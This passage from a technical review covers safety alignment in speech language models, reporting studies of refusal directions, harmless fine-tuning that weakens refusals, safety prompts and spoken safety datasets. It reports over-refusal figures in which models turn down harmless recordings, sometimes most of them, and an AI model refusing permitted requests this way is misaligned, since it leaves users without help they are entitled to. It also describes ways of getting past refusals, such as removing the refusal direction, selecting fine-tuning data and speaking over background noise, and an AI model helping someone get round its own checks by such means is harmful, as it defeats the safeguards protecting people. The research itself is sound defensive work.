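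They also calculated a direction from written requests alone and removed it while the model processed speech. Removing it had 99% of the effect of removing the direction calculated from speech, which suggests that the refusal mechanism the decoder learned from text also operates on audio. All the recordings were word-for-word readings of written prompts, so the model may work from something like an internal transcript.

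The experiment also shows how a probe can mislead. A probe is a simple classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests using only a layer's activations. At layer 8, Foo and Lee could separate the two almost perfectly, yet removing the direction there lowered the margin by only 0.10. Their harmless prompts came from templates, while the harmful ones had more natural wording. When they used natural harmless prompts instead, the effect at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, so phrasing probably accounted for much of the original figure. A developer who trains a probe should closely match the wording of the harmful and harmless prompts.

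Subject to those cautions, probes of other models give similar results. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) could detect harm in the middle layers of six speech models, even though their tendency to refuse stayed near zero. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that harmful and harmless speech separate in every layer of Qwen2-Audio, while written requests separate only from the middle layers on.

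One explanation for why models recognize harmful requests but don't refuse them is that audio shifts the hidden states away from the region where the decoder learned to refuse. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures this shift as the average difference between the hidden states for a written request and for the same request in other forms. It removes any part of the shift that lies along the refusal direction, leaving a vector g, and then replaces each hidden state h with h − λg, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

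Because g has no component along r, this doesn't push the model towards refusing at the layer where they apply it. Yet harmful answers generally became less common as λ increased. The projection onto the refusal direction rose in later layers, much more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The same weights produced refusals once the input looked more like text, which is hard to explain if adaptation had destroyed the weights responsible for refusing.

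The result is less informative about whether the missing step was recognition or refusal, since the correction could have restored either. Guo and colleagues averaged the shift over images, video and audio, so it doesn't isolate the effect of speech. Large values of λ also made the models worse at ordinary tasks.

### Further training on harmless speech

Training can still weaken refusals. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (April 2026), Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr took three finished speech models, Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, and trained them further on harmless spoken questions, as a company might when adapting a model to its own recordings. They froze the audio encoders and trained only LoRA adapters in the decoder, so any loss of refusals had to come from changes to the decoder.

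The main training set contained 6,083 factual questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed, read by native speakers with 11 regional English accents. Roh and colleagues trained each model on a quarter, half or three quarters of them. They then used one of Google's synthetic voices to put 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and another 939 from SafetyBench to the models. A classifier labelled each answer as harmful or not.

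With randomly chosen training questions, the harmful-answer rates on AdvBench were:

| Model | Before training | A quarter of the data | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 32.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 5.2% | 12.3% | 11.0% |

Qwen2.5-Omni gave harmful answers to one of 520 requests before this training and to between 27 and 64 afterwards. On SafetyBench, its rate of harmful answers rose from 3.4% to between 19% and 22%. Across all three models and both benchmarks, the rate rose in 15 of 18 comparisons, and the three exceptions were all for Kimi-Audio.

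Roh and colleagues then trained models on harmless questions that were similar to harmful requests by various measures. In the worst case, Kimi-Audio's rate on AdvBench rose to 87.1%. The training questions were still legitimate, and a content filter would have passed them.

The 87% figure is a poor guide to what developers should expect. The same trained model reached only 26.3% on SafetyBench, up from 14.2%. When Roh and colleagues added café noise to the training recordings, the AdvBench rate was 1.0%, lower than before training. Kimi-Audio also had a learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, ten times that of Audio Flamingo 3, and it made five passes through its data instead of three. Its larger loss of safety may therefore be due as much to heavier training as to its design. The results for random data are more useful because they show what can happen when nobody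 has selected the questions for their similarity to harmful content.

The training set also mattered. After training on the same multiple-choice questions, Kimi-Audio reached 71%, while Qwen2.5-Omni stayed below 2% on AdvBench. Training on answers with written-out reasoning left Audio Flamingo 3 within 0.6 points of its original rate. Roh and colleagues suggest that reasoning before answering gives a model a chance to detect the harm and change its response.

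To rule out a general breakdown, they tested the models on spoken reasoning problems. Kimi-Audio's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 58.4% and Audio Flamingo 3's from 52.5% to 48.5%, while Qwen2.5-Omni's rose slightly. Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni clearly lost more safety than ability. The test is weak evidence for Audio Flamingo 3, because the problems had two possible answers and the model was already close to guessing.

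Similarity to harmful requests may not fully explain why refusals weaken. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that harmless training data can teach text models to refuse less in general when it includes requests that the model initially tended to refuse. A developer can check for such requests before fine-tuning by giving the model the training questions and counting its refusals. The model should refuse few questions about vaccines and geography, so this effect probably explains little of what happened to the three speech models.

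The experiment tested further training of finished models, so it doesn't show that the original speech adaptation weakened their refusals. It does make this plausible, because adaptation often changes the decoder in the same way and with far more data.

### What the collapse in late layers means

Roh and colleagues examined how training weakened refusals inside Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. For each original model, they calculated a refusal direction from the harmful requests it had refused and those it had answered. They then measured the average projection of all 520 AdvBench recordings onto that same direction before and after training. In both original models, the projection rose sharply between layers 20 and 26, near the end of the decoder. Most of that rise disappeared after training on audio.

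They also trained the models on written transcripts of the same questions, to see whether audio itself was responsible. The rates below are for spoken AdvBench requests, after training on the same selected quarter of the data:

| Model | Training | Harmful-answer rate | Projection at layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | None | 7.7% | about 186 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Audio | 20.2% | about 34 |
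| Audio Flamingo 3 | Text | 2.1% | close to the original |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 0.19% | about 310 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio | 9.4% | about 37 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Text | 16.4% | about 42 |

Audio training weakened Audio Flamingo 3's refusals and text training didn't. In Qwen2.5-Omni both did harm, and text did more. (Kimi-Audio is missing because its public training code requires audio.)

Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to the projectors. In their account, Audio Flamingo 3's projector compresses speech into a region far from the one where the decoder learned to refuse written requests. Training on audio changes the decoder's behaviour in that poorly protected region, but training on text does not. Qwen2.5-Omni's projector changes the encoder's output little, so speech and text overlap, and training on either can disturb refusals for both.

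This hypothesis is reasonable, but a comparison of two models can't establish it. Qwen2.5-Omni was trained at five times the learning rate of Audio Flamingo 3 and with adapters of a different size. Roh and colleagues describe its encoder output as reaching the decoder unmodified, but Foo and Lee intervened on a projector in the same model, so the contrast between the two models is probably one of degree. All three models in the study use encoders from the Whisper family, so the same patterns may not appear with other kinds of encoder. A better test would vary the projector and keep the decoder, encoder and training settings the same.

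Roh and colleagues interpret the collapse in refusals as a failure to act on harm that the models still detect. Their main reason is that the encoders didn't change. But a frozen encoder only guarantees that the decoder receives the same vectors as before. The decoder has to work out from those vectors that a request is harmful, and the training changed the decoder. Roh and colleagues report no probe for harmfulness after training, so their conclusion is an inference.

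Zhao and colleagues provide better support from text models, which they trained on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal in their hidden states barely changed. This makes the reading of the speech results more believable, but it also counts against Roh and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning a text model, unlike fine-tuning an audio model, overwrites both detection and refusal.

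The projections also need careful interpretation. In Qwen2.5-Omni the projection fell by 88%, yet the model gave harmful answers to only about 10% of the requests. Roh and colleagues say that text training suppressed the signal more deeply than audio training, but their figures at this data size show the opposite (42 against 37). Text training nevertheless led to more harmful answers.

How the direction was estimated may explain some of this. The original Qwen2.5-Omni answered only one of the 520 requests, so its "average over answered requests" is a single hidden state. The direction therefore reflects whatever was unusual about that request, including its topic and wording. Audio Flamingo 3 answered 40, which is still few for estimating a vector with thousands of components.

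The refusal direction may also move during training. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that ordinary instruction tuning of text models shifts it sharply within the first pass through the data, and that restraining the shift early in training reduces safety risks. This supports the idea that training can damage refusals, but it also means that a projection onto the old direction can fall partly because the model now represents refusal along a new one. A developer can check for this by recalculating the direction after training, provided the model still refuses some requests and answers others.

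Even a well-measured collapse doesn't reliably predict harmful answers. Foo and Lee lowered the refusal margin by similar amounts in several models. This turned 75% of the refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, but none in DeSTA2.5-Audio. A developer can use the projection as a warning that training has disturbed something, but needs the spoken test to measure how much more often the model gives harmful answers.

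### Choosing safer data and adding a safety prompt

Roh and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to train the models on the harmless questions farthest from harmful requests. This worked for Audio Flamingo 3, whose rate fell below its starting point in all 12 comparisons. It worked less consistently for Kimi-Audio, whose AdvBench rate reached 21.5% in one case.

It failed for Qwen2.5-Omni. The AdvBench rate rose from 0.19% to between 1.7% and 10.8%, and in most comparisons the SafetyBench rate rose from 3.4% to between 17% and 21%. The paper lists two much lower SafetyBench figures, but they match the AdvBench figures beside them to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. Roh and colleagues suggest that when a model refuses almost perfectly, as Qwen2.5-Omni did, any further training can easily disturb its refusals.

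The success with Audio Flamingo 3 also needs a closer look, because it is surprising that training on factual questions made the model safer than before. The training answers were often very short, such as a single date. A model that learns to reply briefly may answer a harmful request too briefly to be useful, and the classifier would count that answer as harmless. The published rates don't separate such answers from refusals.

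The second remedy was a written system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, which told the model to refuse illegal, harmful or dangerous requests. It required no retraining and had a much larger effect:

| Trained model | AdvBench, before and after the prompt | SafetyBench, before and after the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 65.6% → 0% | 17.8% → 0.4% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.4% → 0% | 21.4% → 5.9% |
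| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.1% → 0.6% | 24.9% → 5.9% |

This suggests that the training had made refusals harder to trigger without removing the ability to refuse. Roh and colleagues describe these as the most vulnerable versions of the three models, but their results include a version of each with a higher AdvBench rate, such as the Kimi-Audio model that reached 87%. They also report the prompt's effect only on harmful requests, so the models may have refused nearly everything, in which case the refusals would be little evidence that they still recognised harm.

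Other studies give reason to check. When Liao and colleagues added a safety prompt to Qwen2-Audio, refusals of harmless requests rose by 12 percentage points. The rate of harmful answers fell modestly on two sets of deliberate attacks but rose from 17% to 27% on a third. Lin and colleagues tried two prompts on the same model, using pairs of similarly worded spoken questions, one harmful and one harmless. The stronger prompt raised refusals of the harmful questions from 62% to 90%, but also raised refusals of the harmless ones from 22% to 64%.

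Neither study used a model that had lost its refusals through further training, so their figures may not apply to the models in the table. But a safety prompt takes so little effort to add that a developer can try it first, using a test set that includes harmless questions that sound like harmful ones.

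## Assembling spoken questions for training and testing

Safety prompts require spoken questions only for testing. Safety fine-tuning also requires a larger set for training, and published datasets supply little of it. In 2024, Peri and colleagues found no public set of spoken instructions with written answers. In 2025, Yang, Qu and colleagues, who had tested Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, still found no safety training set made for speech models (*Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*). Both groups therefore used speech synthesis to turn written questions into audio.

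A training set needs four kinds of recordings, shown here with invented examples:

| Recording | Answer to train | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I steal my neighbour's car?" | A refusal | The model relies on whatever refusals it inherited |
| "How do I wash my neighbour's car?" | A helpful answer | The model refuses anything that sounds like a harmful request |
| "How do I make an omelette?" | A helpful answer | The model loses general ability |
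| "How do I use a drill?" in a child's voice and in an adult's | Advice to find an adult for the child, instructions for the adult | The model answers every speaker the same way |

Refusals can be a small part of the training mixture. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that, for text models, about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. In a set of 160,000 examples, that would be 8,000 refusals. Speech models may need more, since the same request can sound very different depending on the speaker.

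The training data also needs written refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined 256 examples from a common text safety dataset and found that most answers containing a refusal open with it and then give a reason. A developer who copies this pattern into speech data should also include harmless questions that sound alarming, because otherwise the model may learn to open with a refusal too readily.

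### SpeechGuard's 160,000 recordings

Peri and colleagues at Amazon built speech models on two decoders that had no safety training, Mistral-7B and the smaller Flan-T5-XL. They first taught the models to transcribe, using 2,500 hours of transcribed speech with varied accents, speakers and background noises. In this step they trained only the small layers between the encoder and decoder and the weights that combine the encoder's outputs.

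The researchers then trained the models on 160,000 spoken questions with written answers. The recordings totaled about 150 hours and averaged 3.4 seconds each. The general instructions came from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and the safety examples came from Moss, another public set. The researchers converted all of them to speech with an in-house synthesizer. At this stage they also trained LoRA adapters in the decoder.

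With the transcription training, the Mistral-based model answered 81.4% of harmful questions safely and 79% of harmless questions helpfully. Without it, those shares fell to 63.1% and 55%, probably because the model often couldn't make out the question. The share of relevant answers to the harmful questions also fell, from 98.9% to 88.9%.

Peri and colleagues then tested whether the general instructions were worth including. They trained models with and without the Alpaca recordings, and also tried a version of Mistral that they had first fine-tuned for safety in writing:

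| Decoder | General instructions | Safe answers to harmful questions | Helpful answers to harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | No | 92.2% | 24% |
| Flan-T5-XL | Yes | 97.5% | 42% |
| Mistral | No | 72.5% | 68% |
| Mistral | Yes | 81.4% | 79% |
| Mistral, safety-tuned first | No | 91.9% | 54% |
| Mistral, safety-tuned first | Yes | 84.2% | 81% |

For the two decoders without earlier safety training, adding recordings of general instructions from Alpaca improved both measures. It isn't clear why ordinary questions would teach a model to refuse. Better comprehension can't explain much of the improvement, because the Mistral model's answers to harmful questions were already relevant 98.3% of the time without the Alpaca recordings. The gain may partly reflect the amount of data, since adding the recordings presumably made the training set larger.

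For the safety-tuned decoder, general instructions lowered safety by 7.7 points and raised helpfulness by 27 points. The version without them was the safest Mistral model in the comparison, but it answered barely half of the harmless questions helpfully.

In the same results, aligning the text decoder first raised safety by 19.4 points, from 72.5% to 91.9%, when the spoken data contained only safety examples, but it lowered helpfulness by 14 points. When the spoken data also contained general instructions, aligning the decoder first raised safety by only 2.8 points. That is about 10 of the 360 test recordings and could easily be chance. Helpfulness rose by two points, which is two questions out of 100.

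Once the spoken data was well mixed, aligning the decoder first made little measurable difference. This is encouraging for a developer who has to start from a decoder that rarely refuses, such as the one in Granite Speech 4.1. Mistral had answered only 3.9% of the harmful questions safely in writing, and training on the spoken data brought the speech model to 81.4%.

Peri and colleagues' experiment is a weak test of decoder alignment in general. They aligned Mistral with written versions of the data they later used in speech, so the second round of training largely repeated the first. The alignment was also incomplete, since the tuned decoder answered only 63.9% of the harmful questions safely in writing. A decoder trained extensively on other safety data might contribute more.

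The 100 harmless test questions, which Peri and colleagues chose at random, covered subjects like coding, maths and rewriting text. These questions don't measure how often the models refuse a harmless question because it resembles a harmful one.

### Rewriting harmful questions into harmless ones

Yang and colleagues studied that problem by building three small training sets from BeaverTails, a text safety dataset:

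| Set | Harmful question | Harmless question |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | "Can you help me run an illegal gambling club?" | "Is healthcare free in the US?" |
| Mirror | "How do I teach my dog to kill cats?" | "How do I teach my dog to befriend cats?" |
| Parallel | "How do I teach my dog to kill cats?" | "What is hot cold cognition?" |

Basic contains 1,400 randomly chosen questions with safe answers. For Mirror, the researchers took 50 harmful questions from each of 14 categories and asked GPT-4-Turbo to make each one harmless by changing one to three words, which gave 700 pairs. Parallel pairs the same 700 harmful questions with random harmless ones from BeaverTails.

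Because Yang and colleagues trained on Mirror and Parallel in the same way, the comparison isolates the effect of the harmless half. The harmful-answer rates below are for spoken questions with a written instruction:

| Speech model | Measure | Before training | Parallel | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | Harmful answers | 56.7% | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen-Audio | Over-refusal | 1.1% | 18.1% | 7.8% |
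| Qwen2-Audio | Harmful answers | 28.1% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Over-refusal | 1.3% | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Harmful answers | 10.0% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Over-refusal | 1.7% | 8.0% | 6.2% |

Over-refusal was 6.2 points lower on average with the rewritten twins than with random harmless questions. It was still well above its starting level in all three models, and harmful answers were slightly more common with the twins. For Qwen-Audio, choosing Mirror over Parallel raises harmful answers by 5.5 points and lowers mistaken refusals by 10.2 points. Yang and colleagues prefer Mirror because they subtract the rise in over-refusal from the fall in harmful answers, which weights the two equally. A developer who considers a harmful answer much worse than a mistaken refusal could reasonably prefer Parallel.

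The twins probably help by removing a shortcut. In Parallel, the harmless questions are about unrelated subjects, so a model can score well by refusing any question about training a dog to do something to cats. In Mirror, the dog and the cats appear in both the harmful and the harmless questions, so the model has to attend to the verb.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this explanation with research on text models. It describes how models learn to associate wording from harmful training requests with refusal, and then refuse harmless questions that contain it. Over-refusal stayed high when the researchers used Alpaca as the harmless data, but harmless questions built from the triggering words gave a better balance. General instructions like SpeechGuard's are therefore unlikely to replace the twins.

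Mirror still leaves another shortcut, because its rewriting often removes the alarming word. In the dog example, "kill" appears only in the question the model should refuse, so a model trained on it may also refuse to explain how to kill weeds. A developer can add pairs that keep the alarming word and change the words around it.

(Basic gave the lowest over-refusal, under 1% for every model, but it protected poorly and raised Qwen2.5-Omni's harmful-answer rate from 10% to 34%. Yang and colleagues trained on its full answers and only on the first word of the answer for Mirror and Parallel, so the difference may not come from the questions.)

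Twins are also harder to prepare as recordings than as text. If the synthesizer slurs "befriend", the clip loses the information that makes the question harmless, and training on it teaches the model to guess. Running each clip through a speech recognizer catches most such cases. The 5% limit on word errors that Wang and colleagues used for VoxSafeBench is strict enough, because one wrong word in the nine-word dog question gives an error rate of 11%.

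### Harmful-sounding speech in a harmless scene

A sentence that sounds harmful can also be innocent because of where the speaker is. *AOR-Bench*, the over-refusal test introduced earlier, consists entirely of such cases, and the method used to build it could also produce training data.

The researchers wrote scripts for 50 scenes in six categories: agriculture, cooking, emergencies, games, shows and sports. They used the video generator Sora 2 to turn each script into a video and kept only the soundtrack, because they found that sound generated with video fitted the scene better than sound generated alone. They then used Gemini 3 to describe each soundtrack and propose harmful-sounding lines that someone in the scene might say, which they reviewed and corrected.

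Four language models judged each line with the written description of its scene, and the researchers used their votes to keep pairs that were harmless in context. The researchers then synthesized speech for the lines, ten per scene, and mixed it with the soundtracks. This gave 500 recordings, or 3,000 after they varied the speaker's gender, emotion and speed.

The 12 models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the harmless recordings, about 37% on average. Three people checked 50 of the recordings and judged 92% of the lines harmful without the background and 95.3% harmless with it. Some of the labels are therefore debatable, but far too few to account for the refusal rates.

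The over-refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same model refuses the speech alone. The researchers publish a score that combines the two. With T for the share of speech-only recordings refused and O for the over-refusal rate,

score = 2T(1 − O) / (T + 1 − O)

Solving for T gives the first column of figures here:

| Model | Refused speech alone | Refused speech with harmless background |
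|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 90.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83.4% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 82.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| GPT-Audio | 41.6% | 42.8% |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 26.0% | 20.2% |

GPT-Audio refused about equally often with and without the background, so the scene apparently had little influence on its decisions. GPT-Audio-Mini has one of the lowest over-refusal rates mainly because it rarely refuses anything. Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio look best, since the background greatly reduced their refusals.

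Those two models may have scored well without understanding the scene. The benchmark compares speech alone with speech in a harmless setting but has no recordings in which the background is irrelevant and the request remains harmful, so a model that refuses less whenever there is noise would also score well. The judge recorded only whether the model refused, so an answer that merely described the sounds counted as a success.

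There is better evidence that many models fail to use the background. When the researchers added a written description of the scene, over-refusal fell in every model. Prompting models to consider the background before answering also helped, lowering GPT-Audio's rate from 43% to 18%, although the researchers don't report the prompt's effect on truly harmful requests. A safety prompt pushed refusals of these harmless recordings as high as 100%, so a developer who relies on one in noisy places may find that the model refuses many harmless requests.

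A developer who trains on recordings like these should add harmful requests over backgrounds that don't excuse them, which the set lacks. Otherwise the model may learn that any background noise makes a request acceptable, and a user could get around its refusals by speaking with a video game playing in the background.

### Questions where only the voice matters

When the risk depends on the speaker, the natural training example is one question recorded in two voices, with a different answer for each. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 9,000 recordings this way in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,500 questions each for age, gender and emotion. The words could not reveal the trait, but the right answer had to depend on it. Synthesizers then spoke each question in two contrasting voices, and GPT-4.1 wrote an answer suited to each.

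To test child safety, the researchers wrote 70 more questions about activities such as repairing a lamp, cutting vegetables and using weedkiller. They scored an answer as suitable for a child if it took the speaker's age into account, for instance by telling the child to find an adult. For questions in a child's voice, the share of suitable answers rose after training from 7.1% to 97.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 4.3% to 98.6% for Kimi-Audio.

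The adult recordings matter as much as the children's, because without them a model could learn to refer every speaker to an adult. The wider test on age used both kinds of voice and penalised that mistake, and the trained models answered about 97% of its recordings suitably.

These are very large gains for a small dataset, but they probably overstate how well the models would do with real children. The training set used 11 synthetic child voices, and the test apparently used the same 11, so the models may partly have learned to recognise those voices.

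Yang and colleagues checked for this in the questions about gender. Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio each answered 96.5% of the questions suitably when the voices came from the synthesizer used in training. With new voices from a second synthesizer, the rate fell to 92% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 68.5% for Kimi-Audio. With a third synthesizer, whose voices appeared in training only in the emotion questions, the rates were 90% and 75%. The researchers did not run this check on the child voices, where a mistake could injure someone.

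Training of this kind also needs a separate test for harmful requests, because even harmless speech can weaken refusals, as Roh and colleagues found.

### Synthetic voices and real ones

Kimi-Audio's drop shows that a model can depend on the synthesizer used in its training. Before such training, the choice of synthesizer may matter less. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni on the same 290 items in several voices. Two child voices from different companies led to nearly the same rate of unsafe answers, 70.3% and 69.3%.

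The evidence is less clear on how well synthetic speech conveys a speaker's traits. In *MultiVox* (2025), ten listeners rated 100 samples on whether the voice matched the intended trait. Recordings by professional actors scored 4.6, a synthesizer from the company ElevenLabs scored 3.1, and CosyVoice, an open synthesizer, scored 2.4. But when Wang and colleagues used a later version of CosyVoice for VoxSafeBench, their annotators recognised the intended cue in 91% to 99% of clips, depending on the cue.

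The newer synthesizer and selection probably each explain part of that difference. Wang and colleagues scored the emotional voice samples that the synthesizer would imitate and discarded those in which a high-energy emotion came across weakly. They also had annotators review a subset of the finished clips and resynthesized the unclear ones. A developer who skips these steps may train the model on "angry" recordings that don't sound angry.

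Even good synthetic speech can give slightly different results from human recordings. When people re-recorded the VoxSafeBench scripts, the rate of appropriate answers to emotional speakers rose from 5.5% to 8.5%. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025) found that harmful-answer rates averaged 2.5% with natural accents and 11.4% with synthetic ones, so synthetic accents may make a model look less safe than it is.

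A reasonable compromise is to train mostly on synthetic speech and test partly on human speech. Peri and colleagues trained on speech from one synthesizer and tested safety on recordings of their 15 American readers. They tested helpfulness on harmless questions spoken by the same synthesizer, so their safety figures are better evidence about real users than their helpfulness figures are.

Ceccatelli and colleagues point out that most safety training and testing centres on English text, so covering more accents and languages takes deliberate effort. In *VoiceAgentBench*, Jain, Shukla and colleagues (2025) created more than 6,000 spoken requests in English and six Indian languages. They chose voices whose speaker embeddings, vectors that summarise how a voice sounds, were far apart. This is better than using a synthesizer's default voices, which may resemble one another, but it can't supply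 an accent that the original collection lacks.

Quality filters can undo some of this work. Wang and colleagues' limit on word errors removed more Indian and African English clips than Chinese ones. If the speech recognizer transcribes an accent poorly, the filter will reject usable recordings of it, so developers should have someone familiar with the accent check the rejected clips before discarding them.

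Recording conditions need similar attention. *VocalBench* (2025) provides a practical list: background noise, echo, a distant microphone, lost data packets and clipping (distortion from sound too loud for the equipment). In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) found that real accents, emotion, noise and conversation expose speech recognition errors that do not appear with clean recordings. They work for Hume AI, which sells voice technology, but the finding is unsurprising.

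Noise can also reduce helpfulness. In SpeechGuard, adding random noise 30 decibels quieter than the speech lowered the best model's share of helpful answers from 81% to 69%. Peri and colleagues suggest adding noise to some of the training recordings, which is easy because it requires no new questions.

### Keeping the test separate from the training data

The simplest rule is to split the questions into training and test sets before recording them. A harmful question and its twin should go in the same set, since a model trained on one has seen nearly all of the other. Lin and colleagues split their data this way, choosing 100 pairs at random for alignment and keeping the rest for testing.

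A random split still leaves similar questions in the training and test sets. If the model trains on a question about forging a passport and is tested on one about forging a driving licence, the test partly measures memory. Drawing the test questions from a different source reduces this problem. Yang and colleagues trained on BeaverTails and tested on their own earlier benchmark, but they used Google's synthesizer to produce the speech for both, so their results provide little evidence about unfamiliar voices.

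A developer can measure both effects by setting aside some voices as well as some questions. For example, with 1,000 pairs and 20 voices, the developer could train on 800 pairs in 15 voices. The developer could then record the other 200 pairs in both the old and the new voices to see how much the model depends on familiar speakers, and record some training questions in the new voices to see how much it depends on familiar questions. At least one of the new voices should come from a different synthesizer, and the same applies to background scenes.

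Recording the same requests in more deliveries doesn't necessarily make a test more precise. Feng and colleagues made 8,320 recordings from 520 requests, each in 16 deliveries. If a model gave no harmful answers, dividing three by 8,320 would put the upper limit on its true rate of harmful answers at 0.04%. But if the model tends to refuse or answer a request regardless of delivery, the limit is closer to three divided by 520, or 0.6%.

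## Training refusals into the speech model

Once the recordings are ready, the developer has to decide when to use them, which weights to change, which loss to minimise and when to stop. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the target, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

### When to train and which weights to change

A developer can include safety examples in speech adaptation or add them in a later round of training. Including them from the start is risky because a model that can't yet make out a question is unlikely to learn why it should refuse it. SpeechGuard's model was much less safe without the transcription stage. Yang and colleagues cite research on models that take images, in which safety training during adaptation reduced harmful answers but quickly increased over-refusal.

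Refusals can also weaken when the safety examples are added late, since Roh and colleagues found that any harmless training that follows can have this effect. A sensible order is to teach transcription first, then train on general questions and safety examples together, and repeat the safety tests after any further training. Someone who downloads a finished speech model can only train it after adaptation, the case Yang and colleagues studied.

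Yang and colleagues froze the audio encoder and trained a LoRA adapter in the decoder. This fits Foo and Lee's finding that Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals depend far more on the middle of the decoder than on the projector. Training the projector makes more sense if the model often mishears questions. Changing the encoder could damage transcription, and there is little reason to expect it to teach refusals. A decoder adapter is a reasonable default, but it isn't proven to be the best choice because Yang and colleagues didn't compare the effects of training different weights.

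Safety training confined to an adapter also leaves answers to written questions unchanged in a design like Granite Speech 3.3, where the software loads the adapter only for prompts with audio. In Granite Speech 4.1 the adapter is apparently merged into the decoder, so the developer would have to add a new one and decide whether to leave it on for text prompts.

### Full refusals or only the first word

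The ordinary way to teach refusals is supervised training on complete answers. If x is the recording with any written instruction, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the target answer, the loss is

L_full = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Every token counts, so the model learns the wording of the refusal and any explanation that follows. Yang and colleagues also tried training on the first token alone:

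L_first = −log p(y₁ | x)

The first token often determines whether the model refuses. Refusals from the Qwen models usually start with "I", as in "I'm sorry", so the training target was "I" for harmful questions and the original model's first word for harmless ones. Raising the probability of "I" after a harmful question from 5% to 90% lowers the loss from 3.0 to 0.1.

First-word training cut harmful answers sharply in all three Qwen models. Training on full answers did badly, and Qwen2-Audio's harmful-answer rate rose from 10.9% to 36.1% for written questions and from 6.2% to 19.8% when the whole request was spoken. But Yang and colleagues used different questions for the two methods and took the full answers from a general collection of safe answers, many of which were presumably not refusals. The result is therefore weak evidence against training on full refusals.

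There is evidence that training refusals into a speech model can work. Alexos, Peri and colleagues trained a speech model with a three-billion-parameter decoder on about four hours of harmful spoken questions paired with refusals (*Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, 2025). The share of harmful questions that it answered safely rose from 59.1% to 97.0%. The same decoder, given safety training on text, scored 97.8% on text.

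Yang and colleagues also tested a method for teaching a model to stop after it has begun to comply with a harmful request. The training text begins with up to ten tokens of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. This cut Qwen-Audio's rate of harmful answers to 0.3%, but with these settings the models refused far too many harmless questions for use as assistants. Qwen-Audio refused 85% of them, Qwen2.5-Omni 34% and Qwen2-Audio 17%.

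Which loss to use depends mostly on the decoder. First-word training needs no written refusals, but it works only if the decoder can already complete a refusal from its first word. A base decoder needs training on full refusals, because one that has only learned to open with "I" might continue with "I would start by" and give the harmful answer.

### Moving harmful questions towards refusal

Yang and colleagues prefer a method called Reshaping Representation Space (RRS), which trains the hidden state from which the model picks its first word. In Qwen-Audio, the hidden states for harmful and harmless questions were mixed together. RRS tries to separate them by giving every question a target state and training the model to produce it.

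To find out what a refusal looks like inside the model, they ran each harmful question h through the original model with an extra written instruction to refuse. Call the resulting hidden state Ṽ(h), and let V(b) be the state for the question's harmless twin b without that instruction. The average difference over N = 700 pairs is

Δ = (1/N) Σ [Ṽ(hₙ) − V(bₙ)]

This difference reflects more than refusal, because the two questions also differ in meaning. To filter it, Yang and colleagues used the weights w that convert a hidden state into a score for the word "I". The product wₚΔₚ measures how much component p of the difference raises that score. They formed a safety vector s by keeping the components with the largest products and setting the rest to zero.

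Suppose each hidden state has three numbers, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and Δ = (3, 2, 2). Multiplying w and Δ entry by entry gives 6, −2 and 1. Keeping only the entry of Δ with the largest product gives s = (3, 0, 0), and adding s to a hidden state raises the score for "I" by 6.

The targets are the original states, shifted in opposite directions:

T(h) = V(h) + s for a harmful question

T(b) = V(b) − s for a harmless one

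Subtracting s from the harmless questions is meant to keep them from drifting into refusal along with the harmful ones. Training then minimises

L(θ) = Σ ‖V_θ(x) − T(x)‖² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ stands for the current weights and θ₀ for the original ones. The first term is the squared distance from each hidden state to its target. The second is a penalty that grows as the weights move away from their starting values.

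The table compares RRS with first-word training. Both used the same 700 pairs and the same weight penalty.

| Model and training | Harmful answers, speech with written instruction | Harmful answers, text only | Harmful answers, speech only | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio, original | 56.7% | 19.5% | not supported | 1.1% |
| Qwen-Audio, first word | 7.6% | 3.8% | not supported | 7.8% |
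| Qwen-Audio, RRS | 7.5% | 0.5% | not supported | 2.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio, original | 28.1% | 10.9% | 6.2% | 1.3% |
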